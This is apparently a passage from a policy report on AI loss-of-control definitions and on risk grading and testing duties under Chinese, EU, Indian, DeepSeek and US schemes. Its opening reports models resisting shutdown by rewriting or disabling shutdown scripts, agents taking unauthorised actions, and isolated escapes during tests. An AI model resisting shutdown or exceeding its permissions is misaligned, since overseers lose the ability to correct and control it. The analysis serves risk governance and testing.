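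Resistance to shutdown comes closest to what most people mean by loss of control. Testers give an agent a task, start a shutdown partway through and see whether the agent lets it happen. TC260 mentions models that kept working by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script. An agent may also resist because it was told both to finish the task and to allow the shutdown, and followed the wrong instruction. Repeating the test with a clear order of priority helps rule this out. Even then, the test covers only whether the agent interferes with the shutdown. In real use, a copy of the system might still be running on another server, or shutting it down might be impractical because a hospital can't admit patients without it.

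These measures all concern the model, but the danger also depends on its surroundings. Lianhe Zaobao's summary of the 2026 international report names three factors: what a system can do, how inclined it is to act against people's wishes, and whether its environment lets it have an effect. An experiment described in *The Missing Boundary* (2026) supports the third factor. Over 1,800 runs, the researchers varied the pressure on agents to reach a goal, the strength of their constraints and their opportunity to act unsafely. According to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), agents caused unauthorised effects only when they had both weakened constraints and an opportunity to act unsafely, and the effects disappeared when the researchers restored the constraints.

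The same model can pass with one set of permissions and fail with another, so a finding of "no loss of control observed" is incomplete unless the testing body also reports the permissions it used. Some newer tests measure separately whether an agent can cross a boundary and whether it respects that boundary under pressure. The distinction is useful because a model that could escape but never does needs different precautions from one that keeps trying and fails.

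### Narrow definitions and gradual loss

*The Missing Boundary* defines loss of control narrowly enough for a computer program to apply the definition. At each moment the operator authorises a set of actions. The operator has lost control of an agent if it takes an action outside that set, the action changes something observable in the outside world, and no safeguard interrupts the change. Intending a forbidden action doesn't count, and neither does an attempt that a safeguard blocks.

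With a narrow definition, two testers with the same logs will reach the same verdict without having to guess what the model was thinking. It also guards against false alarms. Stix and colleagues fear that if the term is used loosely, people will raise alarms over trivial events and then dismiss the real danger as speculation. Zheng (2026), in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, a commentary in the Chinese business press, wants to separate three questions: what models have done, how likely they are to do it again and with what damage, and what governments should do about it. Zheng accepts that models have escaped in isolated cases during tests, but argues that these cases don't prove that AI is out of control and can't justify halting all research.

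The weakest part of the definition is that it excludes blocked attempts. If an agent tries fifty times to reach a forbidden server and a firewall stops it every time, testers record no loss of control. That result is accurate for the whole system but misleading about the agent, which the next customer may install without the firewall. Testers can easily fix this by counting blocked attempts separately.

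The definition also assumes that the operator has drawn the boundary sensibly. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a case where the people in charge see exactly what a system is doing, but the harm it causes isn't on their list of threats. The paper also describes people who stop checking a system's output because it has always been right. In both cases the system may never take an unauthorised action.

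A hospital group could gradually lose control of its operating schedules by letting a model draw them up. In the first month, managers might change one proposal in five. Two years later, they might change one in 500, and the two people who knew how to make a schedule by hand might have retired. The managers would have authorised every step, so the narrow definition would not cover this case. The EU's definition probably would not either, because the managers could still switch the model off, although that would mean cancelling operations. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", because people may be unable to say when they lost it, but their taxonomy leaves out human disempowerment as too uncertain. Writers on "gradual disempowerment" worry that the same process could happen across whole economies and governments, with people losing influence even if no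 AI system disobeyed anyone.

Defenders of a narrow definition can reply that most delegation is harmless and often sensible. Few people can do a large company's payroll by hand, and few would call that a loss of control. The managers may also be changing fewer proposals because the proposals have improved. If every increase in reliance on software counted as loss of control, the term would cover most office software.

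Measurement could settle part of this disagreement. An inspector could plant errors in the hospital's schedules and see how many the managers catch, or ask them to run one ward for a day without the model. If they catch the errors and the ward copes, they have delegated the work and kept control of it. These checks are only possible where an organisation already depends on the system, and no organisation has had time to depend on a model that is still awaiting release. A broader definition would therefore give a testing body no extra tests to run before release, so the narrow one, with blocked attempts added, seems better for pre-release testing. Checks for gradual loss of control would have to take place in hospitals, banks and ministries, and the auditors who already inspect these organisations are better placed than AISI to run them.

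## How a grading standard assigns a risk level

Definitions establish which harms count. Officials also have to decide which systems to examine most closely, because they can't examine all of them with equal care. By the end of 2025, companies had registered more than 700 generative AI models with China's cyberspace regulator, according to China Briefing, a business guide from the consultancy Dezan Shira. Officials use grading standards to sort systems into risk levels.

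On 15 July 2026 the secretariat of TC260, the committee behind China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published a draft national standard for grading the security of AI applications. An application is a model used in a particular setting, such as a loan assistant in a bank, so one model can have a separate grade for each use. Mok's *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) summarises the draft for lawyers as a series of steps.

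### Where the five levels came from

TC260's first framework, in 2024, introduced only the concept of grading AI systems, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. It also proposed registering systems that passed a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity or were used in specific industries, according to LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework*. Version 2.0, in September 2025, introduced five risk levels, assigned according to the scenario in which people use the system, its level of intelligence, and the scale of its use.

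Sheehan and Singer called this scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". Ten days after publishing it, TC260 invited organisations to help turn it into a formal standard. *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), TC260's January draft guide to secure AI applications, listed the five levels and referred companies to the national standard for details. TC260 published a draft of that standard six months later.

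Framework 3.0, published two months after the draft, keeps the same three factors and says that countermeasures should match the level of risk. Chinese state media described its greater emphasis on grading as one of the main changes from earlier versions.

English translations of the five risk levels vary. From lowest to highest, China Briefing calls them low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major, while SESEC calls them low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

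### The steps in the draft

As China Briefing describes it, an assessor who follows the draft does four things:

1. Classify the application by its scenario (such as finance, healthcare or education), its task (such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously) and its intelligence capability. This shows which types of risk to consider.
2. Judge how probable each risk is and how severe its effects would be. An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics.
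3. Choose one of the five levels.
4. Give the application as a whole the highest and strictest level that applies.

"Intelligence capability" covers both how capable a system is and how autonomously it works, and a system can rate high on one and low on the other. A chatbot that answers doctoral-level chemistry questions but has no tools is capable but not autonomous, while a crude program that opens and closes valves in a waterworks without human approval is autonomous but not very capable. If an assessor gives both a middling score for "intelligence", the scores won't show this difference.

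Probability is fairly easy to judge for common failures and very hard for rare ones. A bank that has run a chatbot for a year can count how often it quoted the wrong interest rate. Nobody has a count of how often chatbots have helped someone grow a pathogen, and the worst forms of loss of control have never happened. An assessor acting in good faith can give such a risk a low grade by assuming that an event is improbable because it has never happened.

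Assessors must also choose how to combine probability with severity. Suppose one application has a 50% chance of injuring one person in a year, and another has a 0.1% chance of injuring 500. An assessor who multiplies probability by severity will put both on the same level, because each has an expected half an injury a year. An assessor who considers 500 injuries in one disaster worse than 500 injuries in separate accidents will be stricter with the second application. China Briefing calls this step a "comprehensive assessment", which could describe either approach.

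Numerical thresholds help most with grading severity. China's 2007 regulation on workplace accidents uses the same names for its classes as the draft does for its upper four levels. It classes an accident as relatively serious from 3 deaths, major from 10 and extraordinarily major from 30, and also sets thresholds for injuries and financial losses. With a table like that, two assessors can agree on severity even if they disagree about probability.

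Scale of use is one of Framework 3.0's three factors, but the draft's three attributes include the application's task instead. A scheduling tool in one clinic and the same tool in 2,000 clinics therefore have the same scenario, task and capability. Scale can still affect the grade through severity, since a fault in a more widely used tool can harm more people, but only if the assessor remembers to count them.

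### A hospital agent, graded by the draft

The following case is hypothetical, including its ratings. Only the attributes, the two factors, the five levels and the strictest-level rule come from the draft.

A group of 12 hospitals runs a mid-sized model as an agent inside its network. Every night the agent reads patients' records and staff rotas, assigns beds, reorders supplies and moves operations when a surgeon is ill. It can change the booking system without asking anyone. Doctors still choose the treatments, which fits a draft TC260 healthcare guide that keeps physicians as the decision-makers (summarised in LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, 2026).

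The scenario is healthcare. The task is partly decision support and partly autonomous control, since some of the agent's decisions take effect before a person sees them. Its capability is moderate and its autonomy high. For the list of risks, an assessor could start from the section on agents in Framework 3.0, where TC260 names the misuse of identities and permissions, faulty planning, hijacked tools and corrupted memory. The ratings might look like this:

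| Risk | Probability | Severity | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planning error leaves a ward short of beds for a night | High | Slight | General |
| Corrupted memory makes the agent order the wrong supplies for weeks | Medium | Slight | General |
| The agent shows patients' records to someone with no right to see them | Medium | Serious | Relatively serious |
| An intruder takes over the agent's account and stops bookings in all 12 hospitals | Low | Very serious | Major |

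On a scale from 1 to 5, these levels are 2, 2, 3 and 4. Their average, 2.75, would round to "relatively serious", but under the strictest-level rule the agent's grade is "major". If the standard used averages, the hospitals could improve their grade by listing more trivial risks, even though the one real danger remained.

A weakness of the rule is that one mistaken rating can set the grade for the whole application. Suppose an assessor rates 20 risks, none of which deserves more than "general", and has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rating each one "major". The chance that at least one is rated "major", and so the whole application is graded "major", is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Someone who wants a low grade can exploit the same weakness. In the hospital example, calling the intrusion "almost impossible" would be enough to lower the grade.

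Developers and operators face that temptation because they apply the standard to their own products. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, told state media that China is combining companies' self-assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. A regulator who checks the hospital's grade should look first at the row that determined it.

Because the standard grades the application rather than the model, the hospital can lower its grade by making the system safer. If each hospital's agent had a separate account, an intruder who stole one could stop bookings at only one hospital, and the worst risk might fall to "relatively serious". According to the South Korean news site OhmyNews, Framework 3.0's appendix on agents calls for giving each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, with human approval for high-risk operations. China Briefing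 advises companies to design for a target level from the start, since changing a live application costs much more.

Some changes would improve the grade without making the system much safer. For example, the hospital could have a clerk approve every change to the schedule, which would reclassify the agent from autonomous control to decision support. But if the clerk approves 400 changes a night and spends two seconds on each, the agent is as autonomous as before.

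Vietnam's planned list of high-risk systems could run into the same difficulty. VnExpress' *Bộ Khoa học và Công nghệ xây dựng danh mục AI rủi ro cao* quotes a sample entry that covers systems for choosing treatments or invasive procedures only when they act without a practitioner's independent review. The draft decree behind the list also considers exempting systems that serve only internal administration and have no outside effect. A hospital could argue that allocating beds is internal administration, even though it can delay patients' operations.

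Grades also go out of date. Under TC260's January guide, operators would repeat their safety tests every year. After a serious incident, or a significant change in scenario, intelligence or scale, they would also check whether the safety design still works. If it doesn't, they would return to the planning stage, where they set the grade. Replacing the hospital's model with a much stronger one would count as a significant change, even if staff noticed only a better schedule.

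### The standing of a recommended standard

The closing date for comments on the draft is uncertain. Both China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *China* give 13 September 2027, which would make the consultation 14 months long. China Briefing takes the long period as a sign that the committee expects a lot of industry input. A simpler explanation is that the year is wrong. USITO (2026), a trade association for American technology firms in China, lists seven other TC260 drafts released on 26 August 2026 with comments due 60 days later, on 25 October. Sixty days from this draft's release on 15 July 2026 is 13 September 2026. If that is the correct date, the consultation is already over.

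Chinese national standards carry the prefix GB if they are mandatory and GB/T if they are recommended. The standard for labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438, is mandatory, while the one on basic security requirements for generative AI services, GB/T 45654, is recommended. China Briefing expects the grading standard to be recommended too.

A company can legally ignore a recommended standard, but regulators often use such standards to judge whether companies have complied with binding laws. One of those laws, on personal information, allows fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover. State-owned companies may also require conformity in their tenders, so a supplier could need a grade to win a contract long before any regulator asks for one. Wen Yuheng, the legal scholar who called Framework 3.0 a yardstick for regulators, told CCTV News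 that following such guidance voluntarily also earns companies more trust from customers.

In a note to its translation of the generative AI standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, given the "cutthroat competition" and rapid release of models in China's AI industry. The same pressures would affect a grading standard, perhaps more strongly, because a company that grades itself strictly takes on work that a lenient competitor avoids.

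Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn its framework into technical standards and binding rules much faster than the United States would with NIST's comparable guidance. The labelling standards that TC260 planned in January 2025 were in force by that October.

### Grading by use in other countries

South Korea also grades AI by its use, but with one category instead of five levels. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lists ten "high-impact" areas, including energy, healthcare, nuclear power, hiring, lending, transport and education. Companies can ask the science ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact. By the autumn of 2026 the ministry had received only about ten requests, according to OhmyNews, and was revising its guidelines for January 2027. The low number could mean that the boundaries are clear, or that companies would rather not have an official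 answer.

The EU AI Act has a similar category for high-risk systems, separate from its rules for general-purpose models. According to Mondaq's *EU Commission Opens Public Discusson On Draft Guidelines Of Classification Of High-Risk*, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and the listed uses range from biometrics to the administration of justice. The category also covers regulated products such as medical devices. A system in a listed area is not classed as high-risk if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task, unless it builds profiles of people. The duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 for many of the listed uses and in August 2028 for AI inside products, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*.

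Grading by use makes sense for most AI, because the same error can do much more harm in one use than in another. A model that misreads one image in a hundred is a nuisance in a photo album but unacceptable in a cancer clinic. Frontier models are harder to grade this way, because their intended use is a poor guide to their dangers.

Suppose a garden centre puts a powerful general-purpose model on its website to answer questions about roses. An assessor would probably choose "low", because the scenario is retail and the task is generating text. But a visitor who gets past the shop's instructions can get any information about pathogens that the model can provide. A high score for intelligence capability ought to raise the grade, but the garden centre has no means of testing its supplier's model for this information and no reason to think of doing so.

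The problem is worse before a model's release, because there is no scenario to grade. The testing body has only the weights or a connection to a server, and the model may eventually have thousands of uses. An assessor would have to imagine the worst plausible use, and most general-purpose models would then get the top risk level. If the developer publishes the weights, some people will run the model privately, and nobody will grade those uses.

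### Grading by training computation

Grading a model by the computation used to train it avoids guesses about how it will be used. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). The model is then classified as having systemic risk, though its developer can argue that it is an exception. The European Commission can also give a model below the threshold this classification, and it can change the threshold. California's SB 53 uses a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶ operations, to define the frontier models it covers.

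Any large developer can reach the EU figure of 10²⁵ operations. Meta used an estimated 16,000 advanced chips to train one model. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate for chips of that generation, a cluster of that size does 6.4 × 10¹⁸ a second and passes 10²⁵ in about 18 days.

This measure is useful because a developer knows the figure before training begins, so a regulator can learn that a powerful model is coming months before anyone could test it. Two honest engineers with the same logs will also arrive at about the same number, whereas two assessors of "ethical risk" may not.

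However, computation is a poor measure of danger, and it gets worse with time because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed halves every year, an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple, a model in 2026 needs a quarter of the computation it would have needed in 2024. If the hospital's hypothetical model took 4 × 10²⁴ operations in 2026, it would be well below the European line, but it would match the ability of a 2024 model that took 1.6 × 10²⁵, which is well above the line.

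The total amount of training also doesn't show what a model was trained for. A small model trained only on biological data can be more useful for designing a toxin than a much larger one trained mostly on novels and web forums. The total also leaves out ability gained after training, when users give a model better tools or more time to work on a problem. The same model might fail at a task in ten minutes but succeed overnight.

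Computation has often served as a proxy for ability until ability can be measured directly. In a table of safety tiers, the Future of Life Institute (2023) listed 10²⁶ operations next to the tier for systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomy. A regulator could use this number to decide which systems to test. If the regulator assigns the tier by that number alone, a developer can stay below it by training slightly more efficiently, which many will do anyway to save money.

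### Grading by measured ability

Leading developers grade their own models by capability thresholds, which are stated abilities that trigger extra precautions once a model has them. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls these thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the framework, the company evaluates how close a model is to one of these levels, as well as whether it has reached one (Google DeepMind (2025)). This leaves time to prepare, which is sensible when a model's abilities can rise sharply between releases.

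This kind of grade is the closest to what a national testing body produces. It doesn't depend on the operator's plans or on assumptions about how efficiently the developer trained the model. It works only if the threshold is precise enough for a test to show whether a model meets it.

Suppose the developer of the hospital's model sets its threshold at "meaningful help in attacking a computer network". Testers remove the model's safeguards and have it attack a weakly defended copy of a hospital network, and it breaks in on 3 of 20 attempts. If "meaningful" means that the model can break in at all, it is over the threshold. If it means that an attacker could rely on the model, 15 per cent is too low. And if the developer's previous model succeeded on 2 of 20 attempts, the company could say that the new one adds nothing meaningful. All three readings are reasonable, and the developer will choose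 among them a few weeks before a planned release.

Even if the model had failed all 20 attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Testers would need about 300 attempts without a success to bring that upper limit below 1 per cent. A threshold should therefore specify the number of attempts as well as the task, the tools and the pass mark.

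The pass mark should be based on a risk tolerance, a statement of how much risk the developer or the government will accept. Suppose that 20 groups a year try an attack that could kill more than 50 people, and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of success without AI. On average, 0.02 attacks a year would succeed, or one every 50 years. If a government decides that a model may add no more than 0.01 successful attacks a year, the model can raise each group's chance to 0.15 per cent at most. Testers can then measure the model against a threshold of 1.5 times uplift.

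Every input in that calculation is hypothetical, and the real ones are hard to estimate. Even a perfect threshold would be hard to apply with the available evidence. The estimate from the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues ranged from 0.7 to 2.6 times, so the trial couldn't have shown whether the models were above or below 1.5. But without a tolerance, there is no reason to choose 1.5 over 1.1 or 5, and the company can define "significant" however it needs to.

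Developers have mostly skipped this step. An assessment in December 2025 scored the published safety frameworks of twelve frontier developers against 65 criteria, and every developer got less than 25 per cent for defining its risk tolerance. The assessment covered only these documents, so some companies may have unpublished figures. A company has obvious reasons not to publish the number of deaths it considers acceptable. Regulators of dams and nuclear power stations do publish comparable figures, though, and a government is better placed than a company to set them, since the people at risk can vote it out. METR's sample framework (2025) includes a way for developers to determine when risks become unacceptable.

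### The same models under all three methods

The three methods' grades differ most for the models that worry testing bodies most. The cases and grades that follow are hypothetical. "Above" and "below" refer to the European threshold for computation and to a developer's threshold for ability.

| Case | By use (Chinese draft) | By training computation (EU) | By measured ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital agent | Major | Below | Depends on the wording of the threshold |
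| The same model answering questions in a garden centre | Low | Below | As in the hospital |
| A frontier model that writes advertisements | Low | Above | Above |
| A small model that designs proteins for a vaccine company | General | Below | Possibly above, for biology |

The protein model is the most awkward case, because it would get a low grade by use or by computation, and only a test for the right ability would show the risk. A testing body that waited for a high grade by either of the first two methods would never examine it. The body could reduce the chance of missing such models by setting a lower computation threshold for those trained mainly on biological data, as President Biden's 2023 order did before it was revoked.

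Each method is valid for what it grades. A hospital needs a grade for its agent with the permissions and network it actually has, and measuring the model alone can't provide that. For a testing body that sees models before release, it is better to grade measured ability and use computation mainly to decide which developers to contact first.

The testers' results would fit under the Chinese draft's attribute of intelligence capability. If a testing body had measured how often the model breaks into networks and how it behaves when its instructions conflict, the hospital could use those findings when it classifies the agent, and the garden centre could learn that its rose adviser has dangerous knowledge of anthrax. Operators would need at least a summary of the results. Without one, they have to judge the most technical of the three attributes themselves, and many will copy the answer from the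 developer's marketing material.

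## From risk level to testing duty

A risk level has no effect until a rule attaches a duty to it. Suppose a health ministry decides that any hospital application graded "major", such as the bed-assigning agent, must undergo "appropriate safety testing". The hospitals could comply by having their own IT department put twenty questions to the agent on a Friday afternoon, once. A usable duty has to settle at least five things:

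1. Who tests: the hospitals' own staff, a hired firm or a government laboratory.
2. When: before the agent starts work, at fixed intervals afterwards, or both.
3. How deeply: twenty questions, or a month of attempted break-ins on a copy of the hospital network.
4. What outside check the result gets: for example, someone who doesn't work for the hospitals reads the logs or repeats part of the test.
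5. What triggers a new test: a different model, a new permission, an accident.

The ministry also has to say what happens after a bad result and whether any of these rules are legally binding. Four recent schemes differ on nearly all of these points. The EU's code and the Chinese developer DeepSeek's company policy cover models before release, while the Indian and Chinese government schemes mostly cover finished applications, which their operators can change every week.

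### The EU's Code of Practice

The most detailed duties are in the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025). Its safety chapter concerns only developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting assumed that this meant 5 to 15 companies. The AI Act obliges these companies to evaluate their models. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to satisfy the AI Office in another way.

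During development, companies that have signed the code run light tests at points they set in advance, such as when training passes a certain amount of computation. The full assessment comes before release, and under the code at least 20 working days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Testers should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, along with relevant training data and earlier results. Twenty working days, or four weeks, is close to the 30-day maximum in the American executive order.

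Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model. "Independent" means that they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The code allows two exemptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Among other conditions, it must score no higher on light benchmarks, although the developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
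- The developer searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and couldn't appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the code doesn't say by how much.

A search of 20 working days followed by a test of 20 takes eight weeks, not counting contract negotiations. A company that releases a frontier model every two months would have to start looking for the next model's evaluators on the day it released the current one. Standing contracts would avoid this, but they could make a small testing firm financially dependent on one developer.

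Developers also have to define measurable risk tiers and leave a safety margin when they judge whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for abilities that appear after the tests, for testers who didn't bring out everything the model could do, and for safeguards that attackers get round. The code gives no figure, but a developer could work one out from its own record. Suppose a tier starts at 50 per cent success in a simulated network attack, and outsiders with better tools later scored 1.4 times as high with the developer's earlier models as its own testers had. If its testers score 36 per cent with a new model, outsiders would probably reach about 50, so the developer should treat the model as already in the tier, even though its own result is 14 points below the threshold.

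A developer has to reassess a model when the argument for releasing it no longer holds. The code's examples of what can undermine that argument include further training, new tools, more computing time for each answer, a serious incident and better test methods. If the developer makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before it offers the changed model. It also sends the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for instance, their abilities haven't changed.

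Outside testing continues after release. Unless the model counts as similarly safe, the developer gives an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the strongest version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The developer normally can't delay the evaluators' publications by more than 30 working days.

### India's audit guidelines

On 4 November 2026 India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, published guidelines on auditing AI systems. Organisations score each system on eight factors, such as its autonomy, the sensitivity of the data and how easily harm can be reversed, and the scores place it in one of four tiers. The Legal 500's *CERT-In's AI Security Auditing Guidelines* (2026) describes the duties for each tier. Low-risk systems need only a self-assessment or a basic internal review. A CERT-In-approved auditor must examine systems in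 the moderate tier and above at least once a year. High-risk systems also need a fuller assessment and security testing, and critical systems need continuous monitoring as well.

Critical systems must also undergo a simulated attack every year, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework*. If auditors find two or more critical problems, or give an unsatisfactory opinion, the organisation needs another audit within three months.

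A system goes into a higher tier, whatever its total score, if it has privileged access to live systems or if people can't reliably stop it or undo what it did. The hospital agent, which changes the booking system on its own, would probably go into a higher tier under this rule. Controls alone don't justify a lower tier, because the first classification is based on the risk before anyone adds protections.

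The guidelines are legally binding only for the approved auditors, according to Mint's *Centre issues transparency, safety guidelines for AI*. They give no start date or penalty. But companies regulated by the Reserve Bank of India or the securities regulator must already hire CERT-In's approved auditors for cybersecurity audits, as Mondaq's *Strengthening India's Cyber Defence* explains. If those audits cover a bank's AI systems, the auditors will have to apply the guidelines.

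Two parts of the guidelines are legally binding under directions that CERT-In issued in 2022: organisations must report certain security incidents within six hours and keep logs for 180 days. Even these requirements may have little effect. The Quint's opinion article *CERT-In's AI Audit Rules Need Teeth* reports that by early 2023 only 15 organisations had reported incidents within the deadline, and that CERT-In had no data on overall compliance.

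### China's three checks

China has five risk levels, but the testing duties attached to them are less definite. Sheehan and Singer noted that regulators in each sector were supposed to adapt the 2025 framework's grading to their own field, so a bank's duties at "relatively serious" could differ from a hospital's. Li Yangchun describes self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks but doesn't tie any of them to a level, so an operator with a "low" application couldn't tell from the description whether to hire a verifier.

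Spot checks work by deterrence, so their effect depends on how many applications regulators examine and what penalties they can impose. Suppose regulators check 2 per cent of applications a year, and a company saves 1 million yuan by skimping on its self-assessment. The expected fine exceeds that saving only if the fine is above 50 million yuan, which is also the largest fixed sum under the personal information law. If the standard is only recommended, regulators would first have to show that the skimping broke a binding rule.

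Verification also needs test methods that are still missing. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a centre of the Cyberspace Administration, told CCTV News that China urgently needed routine specialist testing for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of safeguards.

The firmest testing duty doesn't depend on risk level. Generative AI services in China must pass government security checks before launch, according to Mint. These rules have mostly covered public online services inside the country, and companies that published model weights on international platforms treated the weights as research tools, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. A Chinese developer could therefore face a government check before launching a chatbot in China but not before publishing model weights for anyone to download.

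### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek, which built its reputation on models that anyone can download, published its own rules for this on 3 December 2026. The policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area the company compares a new model with other developers' models, and the result decides the conditions for release. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, summarises them:

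- L1 models are weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may offer them online and publish the weights.
- L2 models match or beat the strongest open-weight model but fall short of the global frontier. Before release they need a "red-line analysis", which compares the remaining risk with limits the company has set, as well as strict safeguards and explicit approval. Before publishing the weights, DeepSeek must also test the model without guardrails and consider releasing it in stages.
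- L3 models match or beat the global frontier. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless it can show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, and records this internally.

Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out that approval to offer a model online doesn't cover the release of its weights. This makes sense because the filters on DeepSeek's servers don't come with a downloaded copy. If an L3 model lacks the margin, the company can delay it, release another version instead or restrict some of its abilities, according to the business site Inc. Russia.

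DeepSeek can assign relative levels quickly and without estimating casualties, but a level can fall even when the model is no safer. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model in December that gives beginners real help with pathogens and is slightly better at this than every open model, so it is L2. In March a rival releases a stronger open model. DeepSeek's next model, with the same ability as the December one, is now L1 and needs no red-line analysis. If several developers adopted the same policy, the least careful of them would set the limit for all the others.

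DeepSeek could reply that a weaker model adds little danger once a stronger one is freely available. Comparing models area by area helps ensure that the available model is stronger at the dangerous task. But it doesn't help if the first release was a mistake, since the policy would then let everyone repeat it.

Errors in the comparison would mostly make DeepSeek more cautious. It can usually test American models only with their safeguards on, so it may underestimate their abilities and put its own models in L3 too early. According to Actualno, Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced ability to carry out cyberattacks, which lowers the threshold for L2 in that area.

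No outsider takes part in this process. DeepSeek runs the tests, its own ethics committee approves L2 models, and the evidence for an L3 model goes into an internal file. Actualno quotes the company's admission that the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement. The policy is still a change from December 2025, when DeepSeek released v3.2 without publishing any safety tests, which Transformer criticised in *The problem with DeepSeek*. A source had told the South China Morning Post, in *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’*, that the company did test for frontier risks privately.

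### The duties side by side

| Scheme and level | Tester | Timing | Consequence | Binding in law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: model with systemic risk | Developer and independent evaluators | Before release and before major changes | Release only if the developer finds the risk acceptable | Duty to evaluate: yes. Details in the code: no |
| EU: "similarly safe or safer" model | Developer | Before release | No outside evaluators needed | As above |
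| India: low | The organisation itself | No yearly audit | Review covers only governance and security | No |
| India: moderate and high | Approved auditor | At least yearly | Fresh audit within three months after a bad result | On auditors only |
| India: critical | Approved auditor | At least yearly, with continuous monitoring | As for high, plus a yearly simulated attack | On auditors only |
| China: all five levels | Company, third party, regulator's spot checks | Throughout the system's life | Left largely to sector regulators | No |
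| China: public generative AI service | Government | Before launch | Must pass before launch | Yes |
| DeepSeek: L1 | DeepSeek | Before release | May publish weights | No |
| DeepSeek: L2 | DeepSeek | Before release | Needs approval; weights need a test without guardrails | No |
| DeepSeek: L3 | DeepSeek | Before release | No weights without a documented margin | No |

### Who may test

Every scheme in the table except the Chinese pre-launch check starts with tests by the company itself, which has an interest in a good result. State testers don't sell the product, but there are few of them. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, nevertheless wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models in the United States.

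Accredited third parties are a compromise, in which a public body checks that a tester is competent and independent and can later withdraw its approval. India's list of approved auditors works like this. The EU's code has criteria for evaluators, such as expertise in the risk and secure handling of information, but it doesn't set up an accrediting body. The developer picks the evaluator and explains its choice to the AI Office.

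The same gap caused a dispute in the United States in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, independent evaluators would periodically assess the largest developers and their models. They would register with the Commerce Department and report an "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

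Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the bill "pretty reasonable" overall and liked its provisions on auditors' access to information, but he regarded licensing as the bare minimum. Without it, he wrote, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected this and much harsher criticism in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

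One argument against licensing is that an administration that has fallen out with a developer could cancel its evaluator's licence a week before a release. Anthropic has more reason than most to worry about this because it had to withdraw two models in June. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, didn't use that argument. He replied that the company would soon propose requirements for evaluators and was considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping", as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

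The bill's main rival, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, does include licences. The Commerce Department would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unsound, according to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed this model of verification and campaigns for it. A developer's duties would depend on its size. Large developers would need a yearly independent audit. Only those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to keep a licensed verifier (amuseonx, *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*). The sponsors' summary calls this a risk-based system (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), yet a small company whose protein model could help design a toxin would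 not need a licensed verifier.

Licensing alone doesn't stop developers from influencing evaluators through payment. Anthropic's bill and India's general audit rules of 2025 both forbid fees that depend on the outcome, but a developer can still hire a different evaluator the next year. Developers could pay into a common fund, from which a public body would assign and pay the evaluators. A developer would then have to show an unreleased model to a firm it didn't choose, so the public body would need strict security rules and a way to hear objections. This seems worth the trouble at the highest risk level. At the lowest level, where a mistake would do little harm, self-assessment with some spot checks is enough.

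### How the duties fail, and what the remedies cost

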